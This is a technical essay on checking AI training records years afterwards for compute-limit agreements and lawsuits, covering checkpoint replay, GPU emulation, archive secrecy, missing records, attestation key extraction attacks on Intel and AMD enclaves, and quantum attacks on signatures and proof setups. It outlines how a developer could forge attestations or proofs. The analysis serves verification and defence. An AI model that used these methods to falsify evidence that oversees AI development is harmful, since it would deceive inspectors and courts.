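The training data adds comparatively little storage. A model like this learns from roughly 15 trillion tokens, which take about 60 terabytes at four bytes each.

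Storing checkpoints every 1,000 steps looks affordable. Peigné and colleagues estimate that storing 81 terabytes costs about $50,000 a year. At that rate, 486 terabytes would cost $300,000 a year, or $4.8 million over the 16 years of an ordinary liability claim and $9.3 million over the 31 years of a latent-injury claim. Tape would probably be much cheaper, and nobody needs quick access to records from 2027.

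But sparse checkpoints make checking expensive. To check a step in the middle of an interval, the checker has to rerun training from the previous checkpoint. Rerunning an interval of 1,000 steps takes 1% of the original compute, or about $1 million for a $100 million run. If she picks 1,000 steps at random, they will fall in nearly all of the 100 intervals, and she will have to repeat almost the entire run. She could instead rerun ten whole intervals for $10 million, but she would have a 90% chance of missing a fraud confined to a single interval.

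Hardware faults can also make an exact replay fail. If the whole run had 100 to 1,000 unnoticed GPU errors, each interval of 1,000 steps would contain one to ten on average, so even an honest developer would fail an exact replay of most intervals. The hashes from each step would show where the replay first diverged from the original run, but to continue past that point, the checker would need the incorrect number that the GPU produced in 2027, which nobody saved.

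She could instead use the tolerant method, which checks only whether the replay ends close to the next checkpoint. Honest developers would probably pass, but a dishonest one could make small changes undetected. Saving checkpoints every 100 steps would be better if the developer can afford ten times the storage. Each interval would then contain 0.1 to 1 errors on average, and between 37% and 90% of intervals would have none.

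### Repeating old arithmetic on new machines

By 2040 the GPUs from 2027 will probably have been scrapped. Newer ones may add numbers in a different order or round them differently, so a checker can't rerun the old program on them and expect the same bits.

The developer could keep some old servers working, but it would need spare parts and people who still knew how to run them. Cankaya argues that this is unnecessary, because a program on an ordinary processor can imitate the old GPU's arithmetic. For a model answering prompts, the program needs the GPU type, the exact weights, all software versions, the batch sizes, and the developer's division of work between GPUs. Cankaya has built such an emulator and tested it on Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

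The test is encouraging, but it covered a finished model, not training across thousands of GPUs. The emulator was also a proof of concept that Cankaya had not tried to make fast, and slow emulation would be expensive. Each step of a $100 million run with 100,000 steps costs about $1,000. If emulation took a hundred times as much computing power, checking one step would cost $100,000, and checking an interval of 1,000 steps would cost as much as the original run. Computing will probably be much cheaper by 2040, which would make occasional checks realistic.

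It would be wise to build the emulator in 2027 and compare it with the real GPUs while they still work. The developer could archive a large set of test calculations with the GPUs' answers and have an outsider confirm them. Without these confirmed answers, if a replay failed in 2040, nobody could tell whether the record was false or the emulator was faulty. Peigné and colleagues list as an open question how many tests are needed to confirm a GPU's arithmetic.

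### Keeping secrets for decades

A developer can publish a training proof that hides the weights and data, but it has to guard a training record for as long as the record exists. The record contains every saved checkpoint of the model, the dataset and the developer's methods, so the developer has good reason to delete it when no longer required to keep it.

Some of the secrets will lose their value. A company probably won't mind much in 2040 if a competitor learns how it trained a model in 2027. Personal data and anything that helps people build weapons will stay sensitive for longer. Data protection law may also require a developer to erase someone's information from the archive. If the developer arranged the dataset in a tree of hashes, inspectors could still check the rest, but nobody could exactly repeat a training step that used the erased text.

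Encryption protects the archive from thieves, but a developer that loses the key can no longer read the record. Keeping copies in several places makes accidental loss less likely but theft more likely. Cankaya's rule that data must stay in the monitored building makes this choice harder, since a fire could destroy the only copy and the data centre may well close before 2040. The two states might agree on a second archive in the developer's country, with guards from both sides.

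### Commitments to a run that never took place

A hash received in 2027 proves that some file existed in 2027, but the file may describe a training run that never happened. A developer that exceeded the compute limit could invent a smaller run and commit to the fake records on the correct dates.

Recomputation makes it difficult to fake a training record. If inspectors might rerun any interval, the record's steps must really lead from one checkpoint to the next and finally to the released weights. A developer could still pass off trained weights as a random starting point, or present one long run as several short ones, each below the limit. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known random number generator and a short seed, because a developer can't find a short seed that happens to produce a trained model.

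Shavit also suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the run will produce. This is less useful for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

The taps add an independent check, because the developer has to send real traffic through the cables for every step it claims. They reveal nothing about a data centre that a state keeps secret, so an agreement would also need something like Shavit's proposed chip registry, which would record the owner of every advanced AI chip from the factory onwards.

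The easiest fraud for a developer that makes its own commitments is to hand over random strings, instead of hashes of real files, for the steps it wants to hide. If it did this in 2027, nobody would notice until an inspector asked for one of the files, because random strings look just like hashes. The developer could then say that it had lost the files.

### What a missing record implies

All three proposals treat a missing file as a failure by the developer. In Cankaya's design, a developer that can't produce a file matching the hash fails the challenge. If the file matches but the replay gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause may be technical. Peigné and colleagues also reject the developer's claim if the developer can't open a sample, and they don't let the auditor draw a replacement. Shavit compares the situation to a financial audit, in which a refusal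 to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

These rules are reasonable a few months after training, when an honest developer should still have everything. After thirteen years, disks have failed, companies have merged and staff have thrown things away. A missing record is weaker evidence of guilt the more often honest developers lose theirs.

Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer cheated, and that nine in ten cheaters would claim to have lost the record. If only one in twenty honest developers loses its record by 2040, a reported loss raises her estimate to 67%. If one in three does, her estimate rises to only 23%. The loss is strong evidence of cheating in the first case, though not proof in either case.

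Inspectors can therefore make a missing record more informative by making accidental losses rare. They could require several copies and, every year, ask for a few random files and check only whether the hashes match. This takes hardly any computing power and needs no old GPUs. While the run was still recent, the checks would expose a developer that had committed to many random strings. They would also show roughly when a real file disappeared. A developer that reports a failed disk in 2031, before any accusation, deserves more trust than one whose files pass every check until 2039 and disappear after it is accused.

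An inspector or a court can't tell from a missing file what was in it. If a developer lost the records for 3 of its 100 intervals, the inspector can't conclude that it exceeded the compute limit, and a court can't conclude that an author's books were in the dataset. The rules can only determine who bears the consequences of the loss. If an agreement punished losing records less severely than exceeding the compute limit, every state that exceeded the limit would have an incentive to lose its records. Equal penalties would remove that incentive, but they would also punish an honest state for a fire in its archive, so a state would be foolish to accept them unless it could keep copies in more than one place.

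## Whether attestation keys leak before training, and whether anyone notices

A timestamp from 2027 protects an enclave attestation only if the attestation key was still secret when the hardware signed the report. The case for enclaves therefore depends on how hard it was to extract that key before training ended, especially for the developer, which had the most to gain from a false report and may have owned the machine.

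### Published key extractions

Researchers have repeatedly extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors since 2018. Some attacks needed only control of the machine's software, and others needed physical access. "Out of scope" in the table means that the manufacturer never promised protection against that kind of attacker.

| Made public | Case and product | Access and reported cost | Reports that became forgeable | Manufacturer's response |
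|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Foreshadow, Intel SGX | Software only | SGX reports | New firmware and new keys |
| 2019 | AMD SEV, first server generation | Software only | SEV reports for any firmware version | A separate key for each firmware version in the next system, SEV-SNP |
| June 2020 | SGAxe, Intel SGX | Software only | SGX reports | New firmware and new keys |
| 2021 | AMD SEV and SEV-SNP, first three processor generations | Physical | SEV and SEV-SNP reports | Out of scope |
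| August 2022 | ÆPIC Leak, Intel SGX | Software only | SGX reports | New firmware |
| September 2025 | WireTap, SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Physical, under $1,000 | SGX reports | Out of scope |
| September 2025 | Battering RAM, same Intel servers | Brief physical access, about $50 | SGX reports | Out of scope |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail, SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers | Physical, under $1,000 | SGX and TDX reports | Out of scope |
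| May 2026 | BadFuse, SEV-SNP on AMD's "Milan" servers | Software only | SEV-SNP reports for any firmware version | No action considered necessary |

Shen and Qin explain that the 2019 case was hard to repair because AMD's key was permanent. AMD then gave each firmware version its own key, so that a thief with an old key couldn't sign for newer firmware. BadFuse, Shen and Qin's extraction of the chip's secret seed, defeats this protection on Milan servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, notes that the key derivation was sound and that the weakness was in the firmware around it.

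The most serious result for current Intel servers is *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues. With a key from one machine, they could sign any report for SGX or TDX, Intel's newer system for protecting whole virtual machines. Earlier researchers had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

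Their result for AMD's newest servers is narrower, because they took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine but not the chip's own attestation key. That could still damage training evidence. If the approved counting program signs its log with its own key, a thief who has that key can sign a false log without the chip's key.

Chuang and colleagues didn't extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU either, but they passed the attestation check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The AI workload they were running had no protection. A developer could do the same with training, so genuine GPU reports are of little use if the processor's report, which ties them to a particular machine, is false.

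Manufacturers can usually block the software methods, but the physical ones are likely to remain. Intel told the researchers that no firmware update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

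### False reports without a stolen key

An attacker can also get a genuine chip to sign a false report. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on Intel TDX with a device whose parts cost $159. Someone needs brief physical access to the server to install the device, but the rest of the attack runs in software. The chip then reports the measurement of an approved program while a different program is running. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, a simple software patch is not feasible, and Intel and AMD again consider the attack outside their threat models.

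Two recent attacks on AMD servers forge reports without added hardware. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Mior, which became public in November, requires control of the software that runs the server's virtual machines (the hypervisor) and the software that starts the server (the BIOS), according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026). AMD has issued firmware for Mior.

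Unlike a stolen key, these methods require a working machine for each forgery. Someone who had copied the key of a server scrapped in 2031 could still use that key to sign a report in 2040, but nobody could do this with DDRop. But a developer that wants to lie in 2027 still has the machine, so either method would work.

### When the developer owns the machine

Manufacturers designed server enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider. The enclave protects the customer's data from the provider's software, while the provider's physical security keeps strangers away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues point out that many users now rely on enclaves instead to avoid trusting the operator at all.

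A developer that attests its own training run on its own servers puts the checker in this position. The developer has no guards to get past, and it can take a server out of its rack for as long as it needs to extract the key, then put the server back. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer whose company uses enclaves, gives the time as under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. For a developer that spends $100 million on a run, the cost of the equipment is irrelevant.

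Software-only methods are also easier for an owner. Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can put older firmware back on the server, as an owner can. The first step of their attack therefore remains open to an owner, even though AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls it a legacy problem that firmware from 2021 fixed. After extracting the seed, the owner can sign reports that list the newest firmware, so a checker who accepts only reports from patched Milan servers would accept these too.

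Most outside thieves, by contrast, would want the key to impersonate a secure server and read other people's data. They would use it often, which increases the chance that someone notices. An outsider who wanted to forge a report about the 2027 run, such as a claimant or a rival state, would have little reason to do so before there was a dispute. A timestamp from 2027 stops forgeries made later.

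A dishonest owner can choose when to act, needs to sign only one false report, and can then destroy its copy of the key. Every case in the table is a demonstration by researchers, and no developer is publicly known to have forged training evidence this way. That is only mildly reassuring, because a careful developer would leave no evidence.

Forgery is also easier now that the methods are public. A developer that wanted to forge a TDX report from a fully updated server in 2024, a year before TEE.fail, would probably have had to discover a method itself. A developer in 2027 can use the DDRop team's circuit diagrams or, on a Milan server, Shen and Qin's source code. A timestamp that predates every published method for a given machine is therefore some evidence against forgery by the owner, though it is already too late to get one for the Intel and AMD servers in the table.

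### Why a trusted status proves little

Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, which means that it runs current firmware and has no known problem that Intel expects its owner to fix. According to the forum post, they then forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's checking software gave it the highest level of trust.

The status can't reveal this kind of theft because it describes a machine's firmware version, which doesn't change when someone attacks the hardware and copies its key. Intel considers physical attacks out of scope, so it also doesn't lower the status of machines that are vulnerable to them.

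Even a flaw that the manufacturer does intend to fix can stay secret for months. Researchers normally tell the manufacturer first and agree to wait before publishing:

| Flaw | Manufacturer first told | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | January 2018 | August 2018 |
| AMD microcode signing | September 2024 | February 2025 |
| Battering RAM | February 2025 | September 2025 |
| TEE.fail | April 2025 | October 2025 |

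Intel heard about TEE.fail in April, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. The delay gives customers time to install a fix, if there is one. During that time, a checker who downloads the latest status data can still get a clean result for a machine the manufacturer knows is vulnerable.

The microcode flaw let someone with administrator access load unauthorised microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. It affected AMD's server processors from the first EPYC generation onwards. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025) reports that AMD had a fix by 17 December 2024. AMD explains that an updated machine's attestation reports show that the fix is in place, but the reports don't show what anyone did on the machine before the update.

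### How a manufacturer learns of a leak

A manufacturer gets no alert when someone copies an attestation key. It usually learns about extraction methods from researchers, who have no reason to hide them. It would learn about an actual theft only if the thief boasted, an employee talked, or forged attestation reports turned up.

Intel is now less likely to see forged quotes. Its old web service received every SGX quote, but verifiers now check quotes themselves, so a forged one can convince a court without ever reaching Intel.

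If somebody does report a stolen key, the manufacturer can revoke that machine's certificate, though Sakurai notes that this takes time. Revocation also works badly for old evidence, because it is meant to stop people from trusting new reports. Suppose that in 2032 Intel revokes the key from the running example. A checker who applies the 2032 list to every report will reject the genuine one from 2027. Using the archived 2027 list avoids this, but the checker would then also accept a false report if the developer had extracted the key in 2026.

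The checker needs to know when the key was stolen. The standard format for revocation lists has an optional field for the date on which a key probably became unsafe, separate from the date of revocation, but somebody has to know that date to fill it in. Researchers who extracted the key in their laboratory in 2032 can give the date, but if Intel only finds copies of the key for sale, it can't tell whether the theft happened last month or before the training run.

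In Intel's old group scheme, one stolen key cast doubt on every machine in the group. Both manufacturers' current systems give each chip its own certified identity, so a key stolen from one chip can't forge another chip's reports.

This helps only if the checker knows which chips to expect. Suppose a court accepts a report from any genuine Intel server, there are 10,000 such servers, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing its key. The chance that no server loses its key in a given year is about 1 in 22,000. A developer would only have to buy one stolen key to forge a report. Developers should therefore have to register the identities of their chips, with a timestamp, before the run.

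### A model of undetected leaks

The model below illustrates the effect of a timestamp. All its inputs are assumptions, because the published cases show how many extraction methods researchers have found, not how often anyone has used one.

Let p be the chance per year that an outsider obtains the key without anyone noticing, and suppose the server went into service in 2026, one year before the report. The chance that no outsider has the key on the date of the report is 1 − p. The chance that none has it 13 years later is

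(1 − p)<sup>14</sup>.

Let q be the chance that the owner extracted the key before the report. The two chances then become (1 − q)(1 − p) and (1 − q)(1 − p)<sup>14</sup>. The table uses q = 10%.

| Assumed yearly leak to outsiders | Secret in 2027, honest owner | Secret in 2040, honest owner | Secret in 2027, 10% chance of owner extraction | Secret in 2040, 10% chance of owner extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
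| 1% | 99% | 87% | 89% | 78% |
| 5% | 95% | 49% | 86% | 44% |
| 10% | 90% | 23% | 81% | 21% |

A court in 2040 needs the chance that the key was still safe in 2040 if the report is undated, but only the chance that it was safe in 2027 if the report has a valid timestamp from that year. If the yearly chance of a leak is 5% and the owner is certainly honest, the timestamp raises the chance that the key was safe at the relevant time from 49% to 95%. In the latent-injury case that ends in 2058, the chance falls to 19% for an undated report but stays at 95% for a timestamped one. Supporters of enclaves are right that early timestamps solve most of the problem of later leaks.

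A timestamp does not reduce the risk from the owner. Even if no outsider ever obtained the key, the chance that it was safe in 2027 would be 90%, with or without a timestamp.

In practice, the risk from outsiders rises when researchers publish a new method of extracting keys and falls when the developer retires the server. If the developer shreds the processor in 2031, nobody can extract the key from it afterwards. But copies may remain elsewhere. According to Sakurai, the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A quantum computer could also calculate the key from public data.

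The 10% figure for the owner leaves out a worse problem, which is that courts don't see a random selection of reports. Suppose 10 of 100 developers exceed the compute limit, and five of those extract their keys and present false reports. The 90 honest developers present genuine ones, so about 5% of the 95 reports are false. Suppose also that 60% of the developers with false reports and 2% of the honest ones are credibly accused, for example through a leaked internal message. On average, three false reports and 1.8 genuine ones are then disputed, so 63% of the disputed reports are false.

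The figure depends on these assumptions, but it will always be higher among disputed reports than among all reports, as long as cheats are accused more often than honest developers. This also hurts an honest developer, which can't prove that it never extracted its own key. Its timestamped report may therefore fail to clear it when it is accused, so it has good reason to let someone else hold the signing machine.

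### Guarded facilities

*Attestable Audit* (2026), which is separate from the Cambridge design with nearly the same name, responds to TEE.fail by recommending that a neutral third party host the enclaves, since a party with a reason to cheat should not have physical access to them. It suggests cloud providers, whose data centres are tightly controlled and often at undisclosed addresses.

According to the forum post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. To extract a key there, a developer would have to bribe or infiltrate the staff, so several people would probably know about it. A court could question those people years later and examine any access logs the host had kept. If the machine is in the developer's own building, the only witnesses may be people who work for the developer.

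But De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways around the guards. A technician with access to the racks could install a device, a supplier could deliver modified memory modules, or a government could compel the provider to let it in. SecurityWeek reports a similar list from the Battering RAM researchers.

The host also has to be neutral, and the largest cloud providers often aren't. Google develops its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions in developers that rent computers from them. A specialist host without such ties would be more convincing in court. It would need enough GPUs for the whole run, or a reliable way to link its enclaves to GPUs in the developer's building, where the developer could tamper with the connection.

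The machine's history before it reached the guarded facility also matters. If the developer bought the server, extracted the key and then sent the server to the host, the guards would protect a key that the developer already had. Sakurai mentions a partial remedy for Intel servers, which is for the host to factory-reset the machine when it arrives. This removes information an earlier holder could have used to forge reports. According to the forum post, the reset also gives the machine a new identity, so forged reports under the old one fail a check against the host's current list. The developer should archive the record of the reset with the report, because the reset marks the start of the period the host can vouch for.

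### Registers of known machines

An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. A server in a basement can produce the same kind of report as one in a well-guarded data centre, and several new schemes aim to let the verifier tell them apart.

In Sakurai's TEE Anchor scheme, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate containing the identity of its chip, and the checker compares that identity with the one in the attestation. This adds about five milliseconds to the check on Intel machines, and the scheme also covers AMD and Arm. If the organisation sells the machine or suspects a leak, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors. Intel tells people who rely on attestations that they should "understand the physical protection properties" of the machines they trust. AMD gives registered cloud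 providers a special signing key, so a report signed with it points to a particular provider.

These schemes would stop a developer from passing off a report from a machine in its own laboratory as one from a neutral host. They do not help if the developer is also the organisation that signs the certificate, because it is then only confirming that it owns the server. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines.

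Proof of Cloud, an alliance of independent organisations, is better suited to disputes in which nobody trusts the owner. Its members check where a machine is and, if a majority votes to add the entry, record the result in a signed, append-only register. Such a register could provide evidence from 2027 that doesn't depend on the developer or a single host. However, the project is at an early stage. The forum post reports that only the basic level, in which people inspect each machine in person, was operating, and that the public could not yet search the register.

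A register also goes out of date quickly. If witnesses see a server in a guarded building in March 2026 and the run ends in June 2027, someone could have spent 15 minutes with the server in between and copied its key. The theft might leave no trace, because a copied key works anywhere and reports signed with it carry the identity of the approved chip. For the register to serve as evidence about training, witnesses would have to inspect the server before and after the run, and guards or cameras would have to cover the time in between.

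### Reports from several manufacturers

A developer could also have an Intel and an AMD processor attest the same run, each running its own copy of the counting program. This doesn't require a second training run, as long as both copies can observe the same work.

The second report helps a great deal against outsiders. If each key has a 5% chance per year of leaking, an undated report from a single manufacturer has a 51% chance of being forgeable by 2040. Forging a matching pair requires both keys, and the chance that both have leaked by then is 26% if the leaks are independent. If both reports have timestamps from 2027, that chance is 0.25%.

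The second report protects much less against the owner, because a developer willing to forge one report will try to forge both, and it has both machines. Forging both may still be harder than forging one. Nobody has published a way to extract the chip's own attestation key from AMD's newest servers, and AMD has released a fix for Mior. A developer in 2027 might therefore need an undiscovered flaw to forge the AMD report, while a public method would work for the Intel one. That is a real obstacle, but the next published attack could remove it. If both programs get their numbers from the same GPUs, the developer could also leave the keys alone and feed both programs the same false count.

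Adding manufacturers may not help an agreement between states, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake enclave. The forum post adds, as speculation, that a government could compel a manufacturer to hand over keys in secret. China would have to consider that the United States could forge reports from all three companies, even without physical access to the machines.

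The two sides could jointly guard the signing machines, as Cankaya proposes for network taps. This would protect the machines from their owner, but not from a government that can obtain keys through the manufacturer. It would also lose much of the appeal of enclaves, because the states would need inspectors in the building from the day the servers arrived. A developer that bought the hardware in 2027 without such guards would have no record that the machines had been protected.

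## Which cryptographic assumptions could break, and when

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a chip's secret attestation key from the matching public key. Guards who keep a developer away from the secret key would not prevent this, because the public key appears in every certificate. The same machine could recover setup secrets and forge many timestamps. Some evidence could also fail without a quantum computer, if mathematicians find that an assumption behind it is wrong.

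### What Shor's algorithm breaks

In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that a quantum computer could use to factor large numbers and undo multiplication on elliptic curves. RSA, an older signature method that many timestamping services still use, is secure only as long as nobody can factor its public key, which is the product of two secret primes.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method by factoring 77. The example takes the powers of 18 and keeps the remainder after dividing each by 77. The remainders begin 18, 16, 57, reach 1 at the thirtieth power, and then repeat. So 18<sup>30</sup> − 1, which equals (18<sup>15</sup> − 1)(18<sup>15</sup> + 1), is a multiple of 77. The remainder of 18<sup>15</sup> is 43, so the two brackets have remainders 42 and 44. The largest number that divides both 42 and 77 is 7, and the largest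 that divides both 44 and 77 is 11, which gives the two factors.

The only hard step in this calculation is finding the 30. With a real RSA key of 617 digits, an ordinary computer would take hopelessly long to find where the remainders repeat. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a huge range of powers at once. Although it can't read them all out, it can measure how often the pattern repeats.

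Elliptic curves have a similar pattern. If the secret key is a and the public key is Q = aG, the quantum computer calculates xG − yQ for many pairs of x and y at once. Raising x by a and y by 1 leaves the result unchanged, because the extra aG cancels the extra Q. The computer uses this repetition to find a.

Quantum computers would probably break elliptic-curve keys before RSA keys because elliptic-curve keys are shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google's quantum computing group, reports that RSA keys must be almost ten times as long to give similar security against ordinary computers.

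### Why hashes lose only part of their margin

Hash functions have no repeating pattern of this kind. The best general quantum method for attacking them, which Lov Grover published in 1996, reduces the number of attempts to its square root. Finding a second file with a given 256-bit hash takes an ordinary computer about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts and a quantum computer about 2<sup>128</sup>, which it must make one after another. At a microsecond each, far faster than any planned machine could manage, the quantum computer's attempts would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years. A trillion machines working together would be only a million times faster.

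A dishonest developer could instead prepare two files with the same hash and commit to both at once. This takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer could in theory reduce that to about 2<sup>85</sup>, given an enormous quantum memory. But the developer has to find such a pair before it registers the hash. Learning to find such pairs in 2040 wouldn't let someone find a second file that matches a hash timestamped in 2027.

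In 2004, researchers produced two files with the same hash under MD5, a hash function from 1992, and attackers later used this weakness to forge certificates. But more than twenty years on, nobody has published a practical way to find a file that matches a given MD5 hash.

Hash-based proofs are more exposed than simple commitments because, as Repetto and colleagues explain, they require that nobody can find any two inputs with the same hash. If finding such a pair becomes possible in 2040, a forger can use it to build a new false proof, so an undated proof loses its value sooner than a dated commitment.

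| Part of the evidence | What it depends on | What a large quantum computer would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave attestation | Elliptic-curve signatures | Signing false reports |
| Training proof with KZG or Groth16 | Pairings and a destroyed setup secret | Forging any proof under the same parameters |
| Training proof with elliptic-curve commitments and no setup secret | Points with unknown relations to each other | Opening one commitment to different values |
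| Hash-based proof | Hash functions | Nothing practical, if the hashes are long enough |
| Hash commitment to a training record | Hash functions | Nothing practical, if the hashes are long enough |
| Timestamp signed by a service | Usually RSA or elliptic curves | Backdating files |
| Timestamp from a published chain of hashes | Hash functions and surviving copies | Nothing practical, if the hashes are long enough |

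A forger of attestations would target Intel's root key, because with it they could certify any number of invented processors. It is an elliptic-curve key, so a single calculation would recover it. If the developer had registered its chips in 2027, the forger would instead need the key of a registered chip, which would also take a single calculation to recover.

### One calculation, many forgeries

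Babbush and colleagues describe "on-setup attacks", in which an attacker uses a quantum computer once to recover a setup secret. Anyone who has the secret can then forge proofs on an ordinary computer.

In a KZG setup, Shor's algorithm recovers the secret s from the public points G and sG, and anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying G by s. Each false opening then takes a subtraction, a division and one multiplication on the curve, which a laptop can do in milliseconds. The number of people who took part in the ceremony doesn't matter, because the quantum computer finds the combined secret directly. Its owner could also sell the secret to people who have no quantum computer.

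Groth16 fails in much the same way. Its checker tests whether AB = αβ + Lγ + Cδ. The FoomCash attackers could make the last two terms cancel because γ and δ were equal. After a properly completed setup, γ = kδ for some number k that nobody knows, but a quantum computer can calculate k from the public points. The forger then copies α and β into A and B, as the FoomCash attackers did, and sets C to −kL to make the last two terms cancel. The same k works for every false statement about that computation.

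Commitments without a setup secret, such as those in the system of Liang and colleagues, are no safer. In the simplest version, a developer commits to a number m by choosing a random number r and publishing mG + rH, where G and H are public points that everyone uses. Suppose a quantum computer is used to find that H = 5G. Commitments to 3 with r = 2 and to 8 with r = 1 are then both 13G, so the developer can claim either number. The same relation breaks every other commitment that uses G and H.

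### Estimates from 2026

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make far too many errors for a calculation this long. Engineers therefore plan to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and correct the errors as they occur. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that take a lot of resources to perform on error-corrected qubits.

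In March, Babbush and colleagues estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. If run on superconducting qubits that connect to four neighbours and fail about once in a thousand operations, in line with Google's existing chips, the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take 18 to 23 minutes. That is nearly 20 times fewer physical qubits than earlier estimates. Google builds this kind of hardware, and one co-author works for the Ethereum Foundation.

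Babbush and colleagues kept their quantum circuit secret so that criminals couldn't use it. They published a proof that they had tested its main component, which adds two elliptic-curve points, on 9,000 random inputs. That proof uses Groth16, so anyone who builds the quantum computer they describe could forge it.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) appeared the same month and describes a much smaller machine. It assumes that lasers hold single atoms and move them during the calculation. Because distant atoms can interact, the design can pack logical qubits more densely. It is also slower. Each round of error correction would take a millisecond, compared with a microsecond on Google's hardware, and recent experiments with atoms needed several milliseconds.

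The 10,000 qubits in the paper's title refer to a machine with 9,739. Based on the paper's figures for each gate, that machine would need about 900 days to break a 256-bit key. A machine with 11,961 qubits would need 264 days, and one with 26,000 would need about ten days. The ten-day version has to perform up to 130 gates at once, and researchers have simulated the necessary technique only on a much smaller scale. The paper's nine authors come from Caltech, Berkeley and the company Oratomic. All nine own shares in Oratomic and six work there, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin’s cryptography*.

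IonQ, which builds computers from trapped ions (electrically charged atoms), estimates 20,000 qubits and under 26 days. It also sells products that protect data against future attacks, so it could profit from fear of those attacks as well as from confidence in its machines. For comparison, *Resource Estimation for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Programs* (2026) cites a trapped-ion computer with 98 qubits.

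In October, Pappalardo and colleagues published estimates for breaking keys with a quantum computer built from "cat qubits", in which bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, are rare. They estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, and that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take at most 30,000 qubits and about an hour. The elliptic-curve estimate is rougher because they reused operations designed for RSA. Nine of the ten authors are affiliated with Alice & Bob, a French company that develops cat qubits.

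The team's estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit goes only an hour without one, the team expects to need about 45,000 qubits to break RSA.

| Source | Physical qubits | Time to break one 256-bit key | What engineers still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000, superconducting | 18 to 23 minutes | Roughly a thousand times more qubits than today's processors have |
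| Cain and colleagues, sequential gates | 11,961 atoms | 264 days | Error-corrected computing on thousands of atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, parallel gates | About 26,000 atoms | 10 days | The same, with up to 130 gates at once |
| IonQ | 20,000 ions | Under 26 days | About 200 times as many ions as in the 98-qubit machine |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 29,588 cat qubits | About an hour | Qubits that go a century without a bit flip |

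Each company concludes that its own hardware is well suited to the task, but none of these machines exists. However, a forger of old evidence has more time than a thief who wants to intercept a Bitcoin payment within ten minutes, so a machine that takes 264 days to recover a key would be fast enough to forge evidence for a lawsuit in 2040.

Longer elliptic-curve keys would not delay the forger much. AMD and NVIDIA sign their attestations with 384-bit keys, while Intel uses 256-bit keys. The attack described by Babbush and colleagues needs about 4.5 logical qubits for each bit of the key. Breaking a 384-bit key would therefore take roughly 1,730 logical qubits, compared with 1,150 for a 256-bit key, and a few times as many gates.

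### Why smaller circuits may not mean smaller machines

Outsiders no longer have to take Google's logical figures on trust. In May, Eigen Labs started a public challenge to reduce the qubits and gates needed to add two curve points, the step that takes up most of the attack. More than 100 people contributed, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports that they and their AI agents reduced the requirements for one addition from 2,715 logical qubits and almost 4 million gates to 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates. According to the paper, this is not an estimate for a complete attack.

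*Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports an October circuit for the same step that needs only 893 logical qubits and stays within Google's gate limit. The number of physical qubits may not fall in proportion, because it also depends on how long the calculation runs. A longer calculation leaves more time for errors, so each logical qubit needs more protection. *Low-cost algorithm-to-execution framework for surface-code quantum computing* (2026) models an attack with 835 logical qubits. Partly because its circuit uses over a billion gates, the attack takes 4.3 days and over 5 million physical qubits, more than ten times Google's physical total.

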